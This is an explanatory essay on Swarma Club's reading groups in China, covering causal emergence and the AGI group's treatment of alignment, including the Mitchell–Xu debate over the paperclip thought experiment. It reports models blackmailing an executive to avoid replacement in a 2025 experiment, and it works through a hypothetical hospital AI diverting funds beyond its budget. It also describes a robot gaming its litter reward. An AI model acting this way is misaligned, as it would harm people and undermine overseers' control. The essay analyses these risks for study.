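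Diffusion models, which predate the group, are a good example of complexity science improving AI. They learn to reverse a process that gradually turns an image into noise. Their inventors took the idea from the physics of systems out of equilibrium, and Sora is built on it. On 12 August Zhu Qunxi of Fudan University spoke about the mathematics behind generative AI, and Swarma Club pointed to generative AI's reliance on differential equations.

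### Causal emergence

Causal emergence, the other half of Yang's talk, is Zhang Jiang's own line of research. Zhang started the club's reading series on it in 2021 and gave the first talk. According to the launch notice from 集智俱乐部, finding a good coarse description of a system had long depended on skill, but deep learning might automate the search. The club hoped this would help explain how life and consciousness arise.

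Erik Hoel and Giulio Tononi introduced the theory in 2013, with a measure called effective information. To calculate it, a researcher sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and sees how much its present state reveals about the next one. In symbols:

EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the present one)

H is entropy, the uncertainty measured in bits. The first term is high when the system can end up in many states, and the second is high when its behaviour is random.

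For example, a system might have four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with a probability of one-third each. From D, it always stays there. If a researcher starts it in each state equally often, all four next states are equally likely, so the first term is 2 bits. Starting from A, B or C leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the next state, and starting from D leaves none. The average is 0.75 × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

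Grouping A, B and C into a single state gives a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. If the system starts in each state equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state overall and none once the present state is known, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has more effective information than the detailed one, which is what Hoel and Tononi call causal emergence.

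One objection is that this gain depends on how the researcher sets the starting states. In the detailed system, the researcher gave A, B and C together three-quarters of the starts and D one-quarter. In the coarse system, the group and D each got half. If the researcher keeps the original proportions, the coarse system has 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed one. Grouping the states removed irrelevant detail, but the extra 0.19 bits came from changing the weights.

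Hoel has a partial reply. According to 集智俱乐部's description of his talk for the club, he found causal emergence in more than a dozen measures of causation, which researchers had developed independently in fields including philosophy, statistics, psychology and genomics. The explanation given was that these measures share a few basic ingredients. This makes it less likely that the effect is a quirk of one formula, but it is less reassuring where another measure also depends on how the researcher weights the states.

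The objection matters for a method that Yang, Zhang Jiang and colleagues published in 2023, which uses machine learning to find emergence in data by maximising effective information. If the weighting alone can raise the score, the method needs another test of whether the description it finds is useful, such as how well it predicts new data.

In the fourth season, which began in November 2023, Swarma Club considered whether machines could be conscious, using Tononi's integrated information theory. The theory measures consciousness by how much of a system's causal structure cannot be explained by its parts separately. Under this theory, the answer depends on how a machine is physically built, so a chatbot's description of its feelings would not be evidence either way.

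In the same season, the group studied a second definition of causal emergence, by Fernando Rosas and colleagues, based on information that several parts carry only in combination. Suppose a light comes on only when two coins land the same way up. Neither coin alone helps predict the light, but the two together determine it.

Near the end of the fifth season, 集智俱乐部 acknowledged in a notice that sceptics might still ask what the theory was for. The speaker, Rong Yingqi, a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, looked at applications in brain research rather than trying to persuade them.

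### AI for science and science for AI

The 2023 AI + Science group dealt with problems whose answers are easier to check. In the opening session, Wu Tailin divided the field into AI for science, which uses AI to make discoveries, and science for AI, which uses scientific knowledge to build better AI. Wu and Tao give AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, as an example of AI for science.

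Their example of the second is the equivariant neural network, which takes account of physical symmetry. When a molecule rotates, the forces between its atoms rotate with it but are otherwise unchanged. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples of the molecule in many orientations. Designers build the rule into an equivariant network, so whatever it learns about a molecule in one orientation applies to all the others. This improvement in AI then helps scientists model drug molecules.

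Wu also suggested choosing research problems whose solutions would be useful well beyond the original problem and look achievable within two or three years, even if the problem is still vague. There should also be plenty of data and a clear way to judge success. AlphaFold met these conditions, since researchers can compare its predictions with structures measured in the laboratory. Machine consciousness does not meet them, because there is no agreed way to tell whether an answer is right.

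Wu later covered both halves of the subject in an introductory course at Westlake University. The course requires no background in AI or the other sciences, and students finish by surveying the research in a field of their choice.

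## What did the groups teach about AGI risk and alignment, and how far did it reach?

Of the eight groups, the AGI group of autumn 2023 is the only one known to have made alignment a theme in its own right. The club listed the group's seven themes beneath the exchange between Mitchell and 徐:

1. the definition and measurement of intelligence;
2. the principles of intelligence;
3. large language models and intelligence in the world of information;
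4. perception and embodied intelligence, meaning intelligence in a body such as a robot's;
5. AI from several perspectives;
6. alignment techniques and AGI safety;
7. society in the age of AGI.

Swarma Club expected the group to meet for two hours a week over seven to ten weeks, which left little more than one session per theme. The sixth session covered embodied intelligence, the fourth theme on the list, so the group either moved more slowly than that pace or changed the order. It is unclear who spoke on alignment and AGI safety, what reading they assigned, or what position they took.

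The most serious worry about AGI concerns AI existential safety, which Burden et al. (2023) describe in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to extinction, or worse. Burden et al. think such risks are more likely to come from more capable and more general future systems. Two of the AGI group's initiators touched on this subject, Shen Macheng in a talk about robots and Xu Bowen in the reply to Mitchell.

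### Telling a robot what to do

Shen's talk began with RT-X, a Google DeepMind project that applies foundation models to robots. A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Shen planned to explain how such robots cope with unfamiliar situations and what still separates them from a general-purpose robot.

One obstacle is task specification, or telling a robot what people want it to do. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for each piece of litter it picks up, the robot can get more reward by tipping over the bin and picking up the same litter again. An instruction in words avoids that trick but leaves other gaps. A robot told to clear the table might throw away a half-finished jigsaw that a person would know to leave alone.

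According to the notice from 集智俱乐部, Shen connected this to the deeper question of how developers can ensure that an AI system learns abstractions and an understanding of the world similar to those of people. The notice describes this question as closely related to alignment. A robot that distinguishes "rubbish" from "things someone is using" much as its owner does will need fewer instructions and misread fewer of them.

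Shen also wanted this learning to be fully automatic. People now have to collect the data, adjust the mix of examples and design the rewards, which is expensive. But while doing that work, they also notice when a system has learned the wrong thing. Without it, developers need another way to check whether the robot classifies the same things as rubbish as they do, and the outline does not include one.

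The talk was due to end with ways to build a general robot that keeps learning by itself, drawing on fields from control theory to neuroscience. Success would make robots more capable as well as easier to instruct. Nielsen (2025) objects in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment research, however well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Shen's programme seems open to that objection, although a household robot is far from the superintelligence Nielsen has in mind.

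### Mitchell and Xu on the paperclip machine

The club's fullest open text on AGI risk is the 2024 exchange. It includes Mitchell's *Science* essay, in both English and Chinese, and Xu's short reply of 23 March.

Mitchell criticises a view of intelligence that she finds common among AI researchers, in which an individual agent optimises a reward or goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment starts from this view. In it, people tell a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes control of the Earth's resources and turns everything into paperclips. Mitchell also quotes a version by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in which someone asks an AI to fix climate change without making clear what counts as harm. The AI designs a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle.

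She doubts that real intelligence works like this. She writes that most cognitive scientists would see it as a mixture of general and specialised abilities suited to a particular way of life, not as a quantity that someone can increase at will. People's goals are not fixed, but grow out of innate needs and the surrounding culture. Greater intelligence helps people understand what others intend, foresee the effects of their own actions and change course.

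That last step is the weakest, because greater understanding makes someone kinder only if they already care about the people affected, and whether a machine would care is the question at issue. A con artist, for example, understands the victim's intentions very well and uses that knowledge to steal.

Mitchell also doubts that an AI could quickly make itself far more intelligent by rewriting its own software, since people cannot easily redesign their brains. This comparison is less convincing because engineers can copy a model, edit its code and retrain it, which nobody can do with a brain. Models already help with some of that work. Mitchell herself points out that humanity has become more capable through computers, schools and libraries, so improvement need not happen inside a single mind.

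Experts once thought that a machine would need human-level general intelligence to win at chess, translate or hold a conversation, and they were wrong. She uses this history to warn against trusting intuition when making confident predictions of superintelligence. It gives equal reason to doubt confident claims that some ability requires a body or a social life, because machines learned to play chess and translate without either.

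Xu disagreed with Mitchell about whether intelligence depends on the body. He accepted that people's abilities depend on their bodies, but wrote that a system can use specialised knowledge for each task and still have a general way of learning and managing that knowledge. He also argued that researchers arrive at the concept of intelligence by comparing people, animals, swarms and perhaps even aliens, deliberately leaving out biological detail. But he overstated Mitchell's position by summarising it as the claim that intelligence cannot exist in a machine because it depends on bodily experience, whereas she reported only that many who study biological intelligence are sceptical about separating its "cognitive" side from the rest.

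They largely agreed about the paperclip machine. Xu argued that an AGI would have several goals, none fixed in advance, and would learn what they meant from its environment. The goals might conflict, and the system, like people, would have limited resources for pursuing them. He concluded that AGI would not necessarily destroy humanity and that the thought experiment did not apply to it. He drew on work by Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel, who had answered as early as 2007 the objection that AGI was too dangerous.

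Readers therefore got two arguments against the paperclip story and none in its defence, apart from Mitchell's summary. Mitchell describes a fear of "unaligned" AGI that departs from its creator's goals, but the Chinese translation mistakenly leaves out the negative, so it describes an AGI that is aligned with human values and departs from those goals. Xu uses the term correctly in the reply, and the English is printed below, but a reader new to the idea could easily have been confused about what alignment was for.

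### Does having many goals make an AGI safe?

People who worry about loss of control usually answer that the danger does not depend on a system pursuing paperclips or having only one goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any purpose, and switching a system off stops its progress on every goal it has. Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones.

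Suppose an AI system manages a hospital and has three goals: shorter waits, fewer infections and lower staff turnover. It has a budget of 12 units, and each unit it spends on a goal is worth one point to it. Money spent on one goal is not available for the others, so the goals conflict. If the system could quietly divert funds from elsewhere and raise the budget to 30, it could spend 10 on each goal instead of 4. Limited resources, which Xu offered as a reassurance, create this conflict and so give the system a reason to take more.

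A fourth goal, such as staying within the authorised budget, might stop it. Diverting the funds gains 18 points, so if the system counts a breach as a loss of 50, it will leave the money alone. But if it became more capable and could raise the budget to 300, it would gain 288 points, and the fourth goal would no longer stop it, even though its values hadn't changed. The alignment problem therefore remains with four goals. To be safe, the system would need to give the limit enough weight in every situation it might meet, or treat it as a rule that no gain can outweigh, and it would have to learn that rule as its designers meant it.

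The example assumes that every extra unit is worth as much as the last, which is unfair to Xu. Once patients are seen within ten minutes, more money does little for waiting times. Many human goals are like this, which is one reason most people don't spend their lives accumulating power. A system with modest goals that it can satisfy would be much less worrying than a paperclip maximiser. But that depends on the kind of goals it has rather than how many, since someone with a dozen ambitions can be just as hard to satisfy as someone with one.

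Mitchell quotes the philosopher Katja Grace, who finds the idea of taking over the universe as a step towards almost any human goal "entirely laughable". It is laughable for a person partly because the attempt would fail. People take smaller amounts of power when they expect to get away with it. Other people of similar ability usually limit how far they get, but a much more capable system might not face that limit.

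Xu's distinction between AGI and superintelligence therefore matters more than his point about the number of goals. A system about as capable as a person could not take over the planet by itself. It could do so more easily if a company ran a million copies, or if developers used it to build something stronger, and Xu does not deal with either case in his short reply. Most researchers who worry about AGI would also accept his conclusion that it will not *necessarily* destroy humanity, since a modest chance of that would be enough to worry them.

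The idea that an AGI would learn its goals isn't obviously reassuring either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, expect sufficiently smart AIs to develop goals of their own, according to the description of their book in *San Diego book club for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the trouble starts there. Shen had also treated it as an open problem whether a machine would learn concepts that match people's.

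Experiments since the exchange have made the question less abstract. In one that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers worked as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Their developers had trained these models to be helpful and to avoid harm, and the prompt added a further goal. With several learned aims in tension, they were closer to Xu's description of an AGI than to the paperclip machine. The scenario was contrived and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The result is good evidence that a mixture of goals does not rule out such behaviour, but weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

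The problem does not appear to have gone away. Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, independently evaluates the safety of leading models. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, summarised in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Even a complete answer to the paperclip story would leave another danger. Nielsen argues that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would give, including to people who want to build dangerous technologies. An obedient system could help them do it. Neither Mitchell nor Xu considers this, perhaps because the paperclip story is about machines that misunderstand their instructions.

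### Who heard any of this?

The only firm membership figure is about 100, for AI by Complexity. It counts people who joined, not those who attended, and there is no equivalent figure for the AGI group. None of the six talks that 集智俱乐部 announced for AI by Complexity's opening session was about alignment. The closest was Yang Mingzhe's, which raised the hope that measures of causation could help explain what happens inside a neural network, and that research on critical states could lead to networks that are simpler and easier to interpret.

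The AGI group's recordings were for paying members, but anyone could read the exchange between Mitchell and Xu for free. It had first appeared on Xu's account on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, so some readers probably didn't find it through the club. The club's recommended reading below it included two more articles about Mitchell's work, one of them on her account of four fallacies in AI. Someone who followed the free material would have met a good deal of scepticism about AGI, though the paid sessions may have been more balanced.

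Swarma may also have run a separate group on the safety and alignment of large models (大模型安全与对齐), possibly with Concordia AI, but neither the group nor Concordia's part in it is confirmed. If it took place, it would matter more here than anything in the AGI group, because a whole syllabus on alignment could teach far more than one theme among seven. Zhang Jiang's own view of AGI risk is also uncertain. No dated statement by him on the subject has been found from any of the groups, though he may well have discussed it in a live session.

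Chinese scientists were thinking about these risks well before the groups began. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's interest in AI safety to a few of them in the late 2010s. In *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, a research analyst at Concordia quotes a talk from February 2022, by which time Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, both prominent computer scientists, had summarised approaches to alignment from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The groups cannot have introduced the idea to China, though they may have introduced it to many of their own members.

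There was room for the groups to help. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a blunt personal account from April 2023, described online AI safety forums as used mostly by expatriates and people outside China, who wrote largely in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. Its author thought that Concordia, known in Chinese as Anyuan, was the only significant AI safety group, and that it worked only on building the field. One other group did technical alignment research, and its founder paid for everything personally. Five months later, the AGI group presented alignment to Chinese-speaking researchers who might have joined the club for other reasons. They were probably harder to reach than people already looking for AI safety forums.

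Readers who wanted to learn the subject properly soon had a better free source in the Chinese survey by Ji and colleagues, who wrote it with beginners in mind and maintain an accompanying website of tutorials and papers. They write that alignment should make a system robust, interpretable, controllable and ethical. They divide the research into forward alignment, which means making a system aligned, and backward alignment, which means checking the result and governing its use. They start from the concern that Xu played down, citing the 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts and public figures called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

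Influence on government is harder still to trace. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* names Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo among the scientists most vocal on safety. Huang and Zhou headed state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, which gave them a much more direct route to officials than a reading group has. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" (失控) at the World AI Conference, his first known mention of that risk specifically in connection with AI. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautions that it is still unclear whether China's leaders are concerned about alignment in the way safety researchers are. Even if they are, any of several people and institutions could have brought it to their attention.

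A reading group could also do useful work that accounts of this kind miss. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) covered domestic and international governance, technical research, expert views and corporate governance in its review of 2024. A doctoral student who changed thesis topic after a reading group talk would not show up under any of these until they published, perhaps years later.

Such a student might thank the club in a paper, as the club's 2021 reward scheme encouraged members to do. Anyone could search for those acknowledgements, or ask former members of the AGI group what they did next. No known alignment paper credits the group, and no known survey compares what its members thought before and after taking part.
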